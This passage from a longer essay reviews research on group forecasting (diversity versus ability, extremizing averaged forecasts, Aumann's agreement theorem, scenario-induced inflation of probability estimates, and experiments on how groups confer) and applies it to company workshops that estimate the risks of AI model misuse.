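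Most of this gain depends on the two biases being in opposite directions. If the staff have read the same alarming news as the experts and share their bias of +10, the pool scores 140, which is still a little better than the experts alone. If the staff's bias is +20, the pool scores 265, which is worse than the experts alone. In this example, adding the staff stops helping once their bias exceeds about +12.

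| Group | Average individual squared error | Variance of estimates | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 200 | 42 | 158 |
| Pool, staff bias −4 | 308 | 259 | 49 |
| Pool, staff bias +10 | 350 | 210 | 140 |
| Pool, staff bias +20 | 500 | 235 | 265 |

At the end of the workshop, the organiser can see only the variance of the estimates. The variance rises sharply whenever staff join, and its value in the case where they make the estimate worse lies between its values in the two cases where they improve it. The organiser therefore cannot tell from a wider spread whether the staff improved the estimate or made it worse.

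Even if the groups have opposite biases, the gain is smaller when their other errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 between each staff member's error and each expert's, the pool scores 69 instead of 49. Giving both groups the same briefing packet could create such a correlation. Combining machine-learning models involves a similar trade-off. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) warns that making the models more diverse may also increase their average error.

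### Does diversity trump ability?

The best-known theoretical argument for mixed groups is about finding solutions, which is closer to the part of a workshop where people look for things that could go wrong. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a team picked at random from a pool of capable problem solvers can beat a team of the best individual performers, an idea they summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

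Their main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). In the simulation, solvers try to reach a high point on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each solver is a short program with three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the numbers 12, 4 and 5 checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with 4 and 5. It repeats this until it is stuck, meaning that none of its numbers leads to a higher point. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, and the team stops when none of its members can go higher.

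Over 1,000 rings, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for teams of the nine best individual solvers. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers for a given ring tended to have the same numbers, so combining them added few new moves.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. In Page's informal version, the random team almost always wins if four conditions hold. The problem must be too hard for any one person to solve every time, and everyone must have some relevant ability. Any answer short of the best must be one that someone can improve. The teams must also be fairly large and come from a large pool.

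In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The assumptions imply that the best solver sometimes fails, that all the solvers together always succeed, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. She illustrated the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six solvers, and that team always succeeds. The "best" team is the fifty best results from 10,000 rolls, which will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top solver. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers together with a single solver, and has no bearing on whether a company should hire the best twenty applicants or a random twenty.

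Thompson also found a counterexample to the original theorem, in which two answers are equally good and the solvers get stuck between them. Ruling out such ties repairs the theorem. She reproduced the result of Hong and Page's simulation, but when she built teams that were as diverse as possible by their own measure, those teams did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that randomness explained the simulation's result.

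Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that Thompson's criticisms were wrong, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and that she did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. He thought her point about randomness was valuable, but Daniel Singer disputed it in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019).

Singer's side seems to have the stronger argument about randomness. Hong and Page's measure compares solvers position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same numbers. Grim and colleagues built teams without any randomness, choosing numbers that covered as much of the available range as possible, and these teams clearly beat the random ones.

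However, the "best performers" in the simulation were not much like experts. Success on one random ring did not predict success on the next, so the top performers were just lucky. Grim and colleagues then made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights. Skill now carried over from one ring to another, and teams of top performers scored slightly higher than random teams, with 0.760 against 0.756 at one setting. When they let solvers use a wider range of numbers, the random teams scored higher again.

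Romaniega changed the assumptions in another way and proved a theorem in which ability trumps diversity. In his model, one member of the diverse team sometimes makes an answer worse, which can deadlock the team. He wants to show how much the result depends on the assumptions, and does not claim that his model describes real societies. Reijula and Kuorikoski also replicated Hong and Page's models. They concluded in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

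For a workshop, the most useful idea here is that a mixed group can cover more risks. The head of customer support may think of a route to harm that the security researchers would not have looked for, and they can recognise that it is serious once she describes it. Hong and Page's model requires this ability to recognise a better answer, but nobody in the room can tell that 4% is a better estimate than 12%. Their work therefore gives some support to using a mixed group to list risks, and much less to using one to estimate how likely those risks are.

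The case for using mixed groups to make estimates depends on their errors cancelling out. According to the research review in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity has mattered more than individual ability when people estimated a quantity, and less when they solved difficult technical problems. This makes sense because high and low estimates can offset each other when combined, but wrong proofs can't be averaged into a correct one.

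### Why the average of good forecasts is too cautious

A group's average forecast can be more accurate than its members' forecasts but less well calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) discusses Ranjan and Gneiting's 2010 result that if forecasters are each calibrated but give different probabilities, a weighted average of those probabilities is not calibrated and tends to be underconfident.

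Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each have an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecasts 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and is perfectly calibrated. When both forecast 80%, their average is also 80%. But two independent clues are stronger evidence than one. Each multiplies the odds by 4, raising them from 1:1 to 16:1, so the event happens 94% of the time. When both forecast 20%, it happens only 6% of the time.

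The average still has a better expected Brier score, 0.131 compared with 0.16 for either forecaster alone, because the gain in resolution outweighs the loss of calibration. Anyone who judged a mixed panel by calibration alone could conclude that adding people had made it worse.

A similar problem arises when estimating quantities. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that when forecasters' probability distributions differ more, the combined distribution is wider and may be underconfident. Seeking out diverse forecasters can therefore improve the best estimate while making the range around it too wide.

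One remedy is to push the averaged probability towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. A simple way is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. In the example, an average of 80% means odds of 4, and squaring them gives odds of 16, or 94%, which is exactly right. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a more flexible method, the beta-transformed linear pool, which adjusts the average with a curve. The curve is fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes, which a workshop on unprecedented catastrophes doesn't have.

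Extremizing is risky when participants rely on the same evidence. Suppose both forecasters got the same clue from the briefing packet. Each says 80%, which is right because there is only one clue. Squaring the odds would again give 94%, which is now overconfident. This mistake adds about 0.020 to the expected Brier score, while failing to extremize when the clues are separate adds about 0.014. After a good discussion, participants have heard most of one another's evidence, so there is less reason to extremize their second estimates than their first.

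With rare events, extremizing can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose two people both start from a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and each finds separate evidence that triples the odds. Each will say 25%. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by nine, so the right answer is 50%. But extremizing their 25% average by squaring its odds gives 10%, as if neither had found anything, because squaring the odds lowers any probability below 50%. Many estimates of AI catastrophe are well below 50%, so an organiser who extremizes them without considering where people started could lower the estimate when the evidence should raise it.

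### What lasting disagreement means

The two forecasters with separate clues could do better by talking to each other than by averaging their answers. If one announces 80% and the other 20%, each can work out what the other's clue was, and both will move to 50%. If both announce 80%, both will move to 94%, which is higher than either original answer.

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners cannot "agree to disagree". His theorem assumes that two people have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would give before seeing any private evidence, and that they update it correctly. It also assumes that their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows what the other thinks, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) explains that the two probabilities must then be equal.

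The proof starts with the set of all possibilities consistent with what is common knowledge. The first person would assign the event the same probability, p, whatever private evidence she might have within that set, so the probability of the event across the whole set must also be p. By the same reasoning for the second person, it must be q. Both people have the same prior over the same set, so p and q must be equal.

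Real panels violate these assumptions in several ways. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls common knowledge a strong assumption, and gives an example in which two people know each other's probabilities and still disagree, because one does not know that the other knows. But falling slightly short of common knowledge probably can't explain a large disagreement, because *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that substantial disagreement remains impossible under a weakened form of common knowledge, if the other assumptions hold.

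The assumption of a common prior is more likely to be the problem. Scott Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that people with a common prior would agree on how likely each reading of an ambiguous sentence is, and on how to weigh every kind of evidence. Few real panels are like that. Suppose one participant starts at 1% and another at 30%, and both learn something that doubles the odds. They will move to about 2% and 46%, still far apart even though they agree completely about the new evidence. A long enough record of floods would eventually bring two estimates of flood risk together, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

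Participants also know that others make mistakes, as they do themselves, so someone who hears a surprising estimate may reasonably decide that a colleague has reasoned badly, not that the colleague knows something. Anonymity protects junior staff but makes this problem worse. An estimate of 30% from a security researcher suggests different evidence from the same estimate from a lawyer, and participants can't tell from a chart without names who gave it.

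If a group's estimates still range from 2% to 30% after discussion, the facilitator can try to find out why by asking participants what figure they started from and how much each piece of evidence changed it. More discussion should help if people have evidence they haven't shared, but it may not if they have different starting points, or priors. Aaronson, however, asks what grounds anyone has for favouring their own prior over someone else's. One participant might have started at 1% because few criminal groups have ever built new malware, and another at 20% because criminals have misused most new software. Management can learn more from those two starting points and the reasons for them than from an average of the final answers.

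## Experiments on how scenarios change probability estimates

Workshop participants' estimates can also change because they have just spent an hour imagining an attack. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied this effect by having people read or write a story about an event and then asking them how likely the event is. These experiments test only the scenario part of a workshop. Most of the subjects were students or professionals who answered alone, and none of the questions were about AI.

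### Imagining an event

In 1977 Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz had people read case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. The readers knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995) describe the experiment in *Multiple Explanation* and note that later researchers found the same effect with elections, sports and people's own performance on word puzzles. A week later, people in one study of invented social theories were still more confident in the theory they had explained.

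Carroll suspected that imagining an event was enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but did not change their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, asking students to explain the event as well made no further difference.

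Imagining an event can affect what people do as well as what they expect. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested then believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

One explanation is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it. In his review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler argued instead that people temporarily assume the event is true and check how well it fits the evidence, which leads them to neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it. Making a scenario less dramatic would then do little to prevent the increase, since readers of even a dry memo that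 begins "Suppose the model's weights have leaked" would still have to assume a leak.

Tešić and Hahn note that people are more likely to believe explanations with certain features, such as simplicity. In a workshop, a simple story of an attack might therefore raise estimates more than a complicated one that is just as likely.

### Details that raise the estimate

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. An attack on a hospital in March can't be more likely than an attack on a hospital at any time of year. Judging the more detailed event to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

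Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested professional forecasters for this error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they put questions about the following year to 115 participants, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability of an outcome, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The researchers also gave questions of this kind to 245 students. The averages below are geometric means:

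| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

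Each group saw only one version of a question, so nobody could have taken the shorter version to mean "suspension but no invasion", as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an outcome would be if its cause occurred, and then anchor on that figure. Someone might give an invasion a 1% chance, and a break in relations after an invasion a 30% chance. The probability of both is 0.3%, but anchoring on the 30% raises their estimate.

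A suggested cause has more effect if people would not have thought of it themselves. In another experiment, students ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman by how likely they were. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the conclusion that he was a drug addict. When it also said that he did so to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman think the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind.

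Organisers of a mixed workshop invite staff such as the head of customer support partly to hear about routes to harm that the specialists haven't considered, but these routes are the most likely to inflate the specialists' estimates.

But the specialists may also be right to raise their estimates. Some of the forecasters in Istanbul who saw only the shorter question may not have thought of Poland, and if so, their 0.14% was too low. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which was further from a sensible figure. When estimates rise after a scenario in a workshop, it is similarly unclear whether participants learned something or were only impressed by a story.

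### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. In their theory, people compare the strength of the evidence, or "support", for a description with the support for its alternative:

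Judged probability = support for the description / (support for the description + support for the alternative)

Breaking a description into specific cases, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, generally increases its support. It may remind people of cases they had forgotten, or make them pay more attention to cases they already had in mind.

In the invented workshop, this can push the total for the three scenarios above 100%. Suppose that people's support is 3 for a leak, 4 for users getting around the safeguards and 5 for neither when all three are named, and that they give a scenario only half its support when it isn't named.

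| Scenario | Asked about on its own | All three named together |
|---|---|---|
| Weights leak | 3 / (3 + 4.5) = 40% | 3 / 12 = 25% |
| No leak, but users get around the safeguards | 4 / (4 + 4) = 50% | 4 / 12 = 33% |
| Neither | 5 / (5 + 3.5) = 59% | 5 / 12 = 42% |
| Total | 149% | 100% |

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found a similar excess among doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later but within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164%, although the physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes.

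Half of a group of 149 medical students estimated the probability that the same patient would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half estimated the probability that he would die. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so the physicians were not simply overestimating whatever they were asked about. When the only two possibilities are "survive" and "die", both are equally unspecific, and neither estimate is raised by a more detailed description.

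Redelmeier and colleagues found that making people's answers add up to 100% isn't enough to solve the problem. They described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors, and told them that she had only one condition and that the probabilities should therefore add up to 100%. One group chose among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave gastroenteritis 31% on average. The other group, whose list also included appendicitis and two other diagnoses, gave gastroenteritis only 16%. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second group gave the same possibilities, now split into three named diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%.

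A workshop that describes four ways for criminals to succeed, but groups all the ways they could fail under "no harm", may get estimates of harm that are too high, even though the probabilities add up to 100%. For example, if the support is 1 for harm and 9 for no harm, people will say that harm has a 10% chance. If describing the four routes doubles the support for harm, they will say 18% for harm and 82% for no harm.

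### What happened to Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The economist Bryan Caplan summarised them for Econlib (2006). The experts imagined various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

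Tetlock's explanation is that as the stories became more specific, people found it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind. In one storyline, Quebec secedes, and then the eastern provinces cling to Ontario while Alberta considers joining the United States.

The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. "Foxes" who specialised in the topic were the worst affected. "Fox" is Tetlock's term for an open-minded thinker, who usually forecasts better than a "hedgehog", who relies on one big theory. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the strange scenarios, so the scenarios affected them less. The specialist foxes may have been affected most because they were willing to take a strange story seriously and knew enough to make it convincing. If so, workshop scenarios could most distort the estimates of the people who would otherwise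 forecast best.

Scaling the inflated numbers back to 100% doesn't necessarily repair them. The invented expert below ends up with the same total as Tetlock's average expert:

| Outcome | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 75% | 78% | 49.4% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 15% | 40% | 25.3% |
| Several provinces leave | 7% | 24% | 15.2% |
| Canada breaks up completely | 3% | 16% | 10.1% |
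| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |
| Average Brier score if Canada stays together | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.088 |

Scaling makes this expert's score even worse. The stories had hardly changed the estimate for Canada staying together, but scaling cuts it by more than a third to offset the inflated estimates.

The loss of accuracy in Tetlock's experiments is weaker evidence than the 158% total because it depended on what happened. Canada did not break up, and an exercise that makes change seem more likely will always reduce accuracy when things stay the same. The same exercise might have improved the experts' scores before the collapse of the Soviet Union. But a total of 158% is a mistake whatever happens. In a later forecasting class published by Edge, Tetlock called a total above one "a warning sign that you're incoherent".

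### Explaining more than one outcome

If explaining one outcome makes it seem more likely, explaining a second might counteract that effect. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an early test of this. In 1982 the psychologist Craig Anderson gave people data on firefighters' attitudes to risk and their job performance, and asked them to explain why the two might be related. He then told them that the data were fictional. They still believed in the relationship, but less strongly if they had also written an explanation of the opposite one. Even those who had explained both leaned towards the relationship they had explained first. Having people describe both possible relationships before they saw any data worked equally well.

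Hirt and Markman tested why explaining a second outcome reduces bias. People might average the two outcomes, or get confused and choose the middle of the scale. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used questions with more than two outcomes. Suppose someone explains why a pupil's marks might improve, and then why they might stay the same. If people average the two outcomes, this person should still lean towards improvement. But explaining any plausible alternative reduced the bias, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first outcome. Participants had gone on to consider other outcomes they hadn't been asked to explain. The alternative had to seem plausible to them, so a token happy ending that no workshop participant believes would probably help little.

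These results seem to conflict with Tetlock's, since his experts considered many outcomes and did worse. The difference may come from how people gave their answers. When two outcomes are at opposite ends of one scale, moving towards one means moving away from the other. Tetlock's experts could, and did, raise the probability of every outcome at once. Their scenarios also ran through several steps, each with its own details.

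### Wider ranges, better decisions and better calibration

Consultants often promote scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. This can mean that people give wider ranges, make better decisions or become better calibrated, depending on who makes the claim. An exercise can achieve one of these without the others.

Suppose participants give 90% ranges for 20 quantities, and only 12 of the ranges contain the true value. If scenarios lead them to widen their ranges until 18 contain it, they are well calibrated. But if 18 of the original ranges already contained the true value, widening them would make the participants underconfident and give management less information.

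A probability estimate for a single event has no such range to widen, so an exercise that leads people to consider more possibilities may simply raise the estimate. If a participant moves from 2% to 10% on a batch of similar questions, their expected Brier score improves only if more than 6% of the events happen. For most catastrophes, nobody knows whether the true rate is above or below 6%.

Litchfield and Fan ran two experiments on decision-making in which participants read about a manager at a burger chain who blamed dishonest employees for constant theft. Some participants gave one explanation for the problem and others gave several. Those who gave several produced more detailed and better alternative explanations, and were more willing to delay action while they looked for information. But having several good explanations could also make people feel that they needed no more data. The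 experiments did not test whether anyone's probability estimates were accurate.

The way someone lists the possibilities can also change a decision. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with a fever and a headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. Of the students given only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those also given four more serious conditions. Whether the extra scans were a good idea depends on how common those conditions are in such patients. Similarly, whether a company is right to delay a release after a frightening workshop depends on how likely the workshop's scenarios are.

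Evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament about world events, in which researchers gave participants less than an hour of training a year. *Better forecasting* reports limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, but describes this programme as a rare exception. Some participants learned about probability, and others learned to build scenarios by questioning assumptions, identifying what drives events and considering the best and worst cases. However, the scenario training also taught participants to make their probabilities add up to 100%, so it did not test the effect of scenarios alone.

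There is much less evidence on full scenario planning as companies practise it. Litchfield and Fan wrote in 2007 that rigorous studies were scarce, and pointed to only three. They noted a general consensus that scenario planning, if done properly, may make managers more willing to consider alternatives. That would be a good reason to hold a workshop, but it would not be a reason to trust the resulting probability estimates.

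### Limiting the inflation

Private estimates made before the scenarios can reveal whether the scenarios inflate later estimates, but they don't prevent it. A company that runs several workshops could also randomly choose some groups to discuss the evidence without scenarios. It would learn very little from comparing two halves of a single eight-person workshop.

The scenarios should describe safe outcomes in as much detail as dangerous ones. In the malware example, the group could imagine one gang that gives up because its code keeps failing, another that keeps its existing tools because they are cheaper, and a third whose accounts the company closes in time. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. The experiments on second explanations suggest that participants should work out these endings themselves and that the endings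 need to be believable.

Participants should then divide 100 points among all the outcomes at once, so that they can't raise one without lowering another. This is safer than letting them judge each outcome separately and scaling the answers afterwards. However, it only ensures that the estimates add up correctly. The list of outcomes needs as much care, as the doctors' disagreement about gastroenteritis shows.

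Asking for counts instead of percentages may also help. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the second group is part of the first, 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. Such errors were much less common when participants estimated the number of men instead. In a workshop, the facilitator could ask, "If 100 companies released a model like this one, how many would see this harm within two years?" The benefit may be smaller for an unprecedented event, though, because people have to imagine the 100 companies.

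None of these measures can fully separate learning from inflation, so the facilitator should ask anyone whose estimate rose what they learned. A security researcher who moves from 2% to 10% might answer that she had not realised how quickly users get around the safeguards, a claim the company can check against its records. If she can only say that the attack now seems more real to her, her first estimate is probably better.

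## Experiments on who is in the group and how they confer

Researchers can test how to choose a group, and how its members should confer, by asking questions whose answers they know or will soon learn. The studies in this section used questions about facts, sales figures and world events. None covered AI catastrophes, and few of the groups were as mixed as a company workshop would be.

### Reputation as a guide to accuracy

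*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested the obvious way to choose experts, by reputation, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, quarantine and frog biology. They described their experience to one another, in some workshops for only about a minute, and then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their field. They answered five to ten such questions, discussed the answers and answered again.

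People largely agreed about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them. But the colleagues' ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, and none of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. In the final round, higher-rated people were slightly more accurate in five of the six workshops. The average correlation was about 0.2, which would mean that the ratings explain about 4% of the differences in accuracy. The workshops had 13 to 25 people each, too few to confirm an effect of that size, so reputation may still be a weak guide to accuracy.

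This is a good reason to invite junior specialists, but not to ask people about subjects outside their field, such as a lawyer about malware. The organisers had chosen every participant for relevant experience or training, and Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts estimated facts in their own field better than lay people did.

The group's average also did about as well as, or better than, the most highly regarded person in each workshop. This comparison slightly favors the group because it uses the group's answers from after the discussion and the individual's from before it. In the frog workshop, several of the most experienced people improved substantially after hearing the others.

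### Generalists with a track record

Past accuracy is a better guide than reputation. The evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

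After the first year, the researchers took the top 2%, named them "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of 12. In the second year, these 60 people beat every other group by a wide margin. If they had merely been lucky in the first year, their scores should have slipped back towards the average.

The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, on which the worst score is 2 and a forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

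| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters, in teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Some of the superforecasters' lead came from effort. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. They also worked with one another, so the table can't separate their own skill from the benefit of having good teammates. And they knew something about politics. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of 743 of the project's participants, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found that political knowledge predicted accuracy, as did cognitive ability and open-mindedness. So a generalist invited to a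 workshop on malware may need time to read about the subject.

The researchers randomly assigned the ordinary forecasters to work in teams or alone, so the difference between the two groups is good evidence that teamwork helped. Team members shared news articles and explained their reasoning on a website, and those who commented more were more accurate. But the benefit of teamwork was much larger at the end of a question than at the start. Among trained forecasters, working in a team reduced the average score by about 5% in the first week and by a third in the last. A one-day workshop on a distant event is more like the first week, before there is any news to share.

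A good method can do very badly on a rare event, as one question from the first year shows. Forecasters estimated the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

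### Diversity on its own

The superforecasters came from many fields, but the researchers selected them for accuracy, not variety. Stephanie de Oliveira and Richard Nisbett tested variety more directly in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (2018), using simulations and seven surveys. They found that a small, socially diverse crowd does better than a homogeneous one only when people's social group has at least a moderate effect on their estimates and the groups' average estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Real questions rarely met these conditions, and the typical gain was very small.

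That result agrees with the arithmetic of pooling staff and experts, where most of the gain depended on the two groups having opposite biases. But it may understate what a company can gain, because a security researcher and a head of customer support see different evidence every day, while two people who differ in age or sex may not.

### Seeing other people's answers

Group members can influence one another even without speaking. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw neither. The researchers paid students for accuracy, so nobody had a financial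 reason to conform.

When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. They also became more confident than students who saw no one else's answers, and the range of their answers became a worse guide to where the truth lay. To measure this, the researchers lined up the 12 answers by size and counted inwards from the nearer end to the true value. A true value in the middle scored 6, and one outside the range scored 0. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one. A report that "estimates converged to between 4% and 8%" might therefore reassure management even when the convergence came only from people copying one another.

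Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online, placed most of them in networks of 40, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Participants answered three times. Before the second and third answers, they saw the average answer of the people linked to them.

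In the half of the networks where everyone had the same number of links, the spread of answers fell by 43% and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. The error seems to have fallen because people with accurate first answers changed them less, and so pulled the others towards the truth. When participants revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the group's accuracy did not improve significantly.

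In the other networks, one randomly chosen person had many more links than anyone else, and the result depended on that person's first answer. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that answer pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away from it.

A workshop can end up with such a central person even if nobody planned it. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvat (2020) argue in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* that open discussion tends to give talkative or persuasive people extra influence, even in a group that looks equal. If a research director does most of the talking, eight people's estimates may contain little more information than the director's own.

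### One-minute debates

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people give reasons, which neither Lorenz and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues did. The participants were an audience of 5,180 at a live event. They first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

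Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. A second attempt without discussion reduced error by less than 3%, so extra time to think can't explain the gain.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the groups' answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident person, but the groups' real answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. In a repeat of the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. People don't always know how they reached a decision, but both results suggest that the groups reasoned together rather than following a simple rule.

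Discussion made people's answers more alike within each group but pushed different groups further apart. Averaging second answers from people who had all been in different groups gave an error 26% lower, on average, than averaging the answers of whole groups. For an organiser, this suggests splitting 20 participants into four separate discussions, so that one persuasive mistake can't affect everybody.

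### Why the results differ

| Study | What people exchanged | Spread of answers | Error of the group's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Numbers, in groups of 12 | Fell | No significant change |
| Becker, Brackbill and Centola | Numbers, in equal networks of 40 | Fell by 43% | Fell by 10% |
| Navajas and colleagues | Reasons and numbers, in groups of five | Fell within groups, rose between them | Fell, by about half for four group answers |

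The first two results conflict less than they seem to. Lorenz and colleagues did not find that the group's figure got worse, and its error fell slightly in some conditions. Simulations by Becker and his co-authors suggest that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain like theirs. But a later experiment with financial forecasts didn't reproduce their gain, so it is fair to expect a small improvement or none from exchanging numbers alone.

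*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how people's first answers are distributed. The Swiss murder question shows how this can happen. The true figure was 198, the median first answer was 170, and a few wild guesses raised the mean to 838. Someone who answered 170 would have come closer to the truth by moving slightly towards the mean, but would have gone far past it by moving halfway. Estimates of small probabilities are often lopsided in the same way, so a facilitator who shows the group its mean may pull everyone upwards.

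Payment doesn't explain the difference between the first two studies, since both rewarded people for their own accuracy. But it may affect how much people copy each other. In *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), participants who earned money for their own accuracy converged on the group's mean, and the group's estimate was less accurate. Participants rewarded for the group's accuracy gave more varied answers. An employee who will be judged on their own estimate has a similar reason to keep it close to everyone else's.

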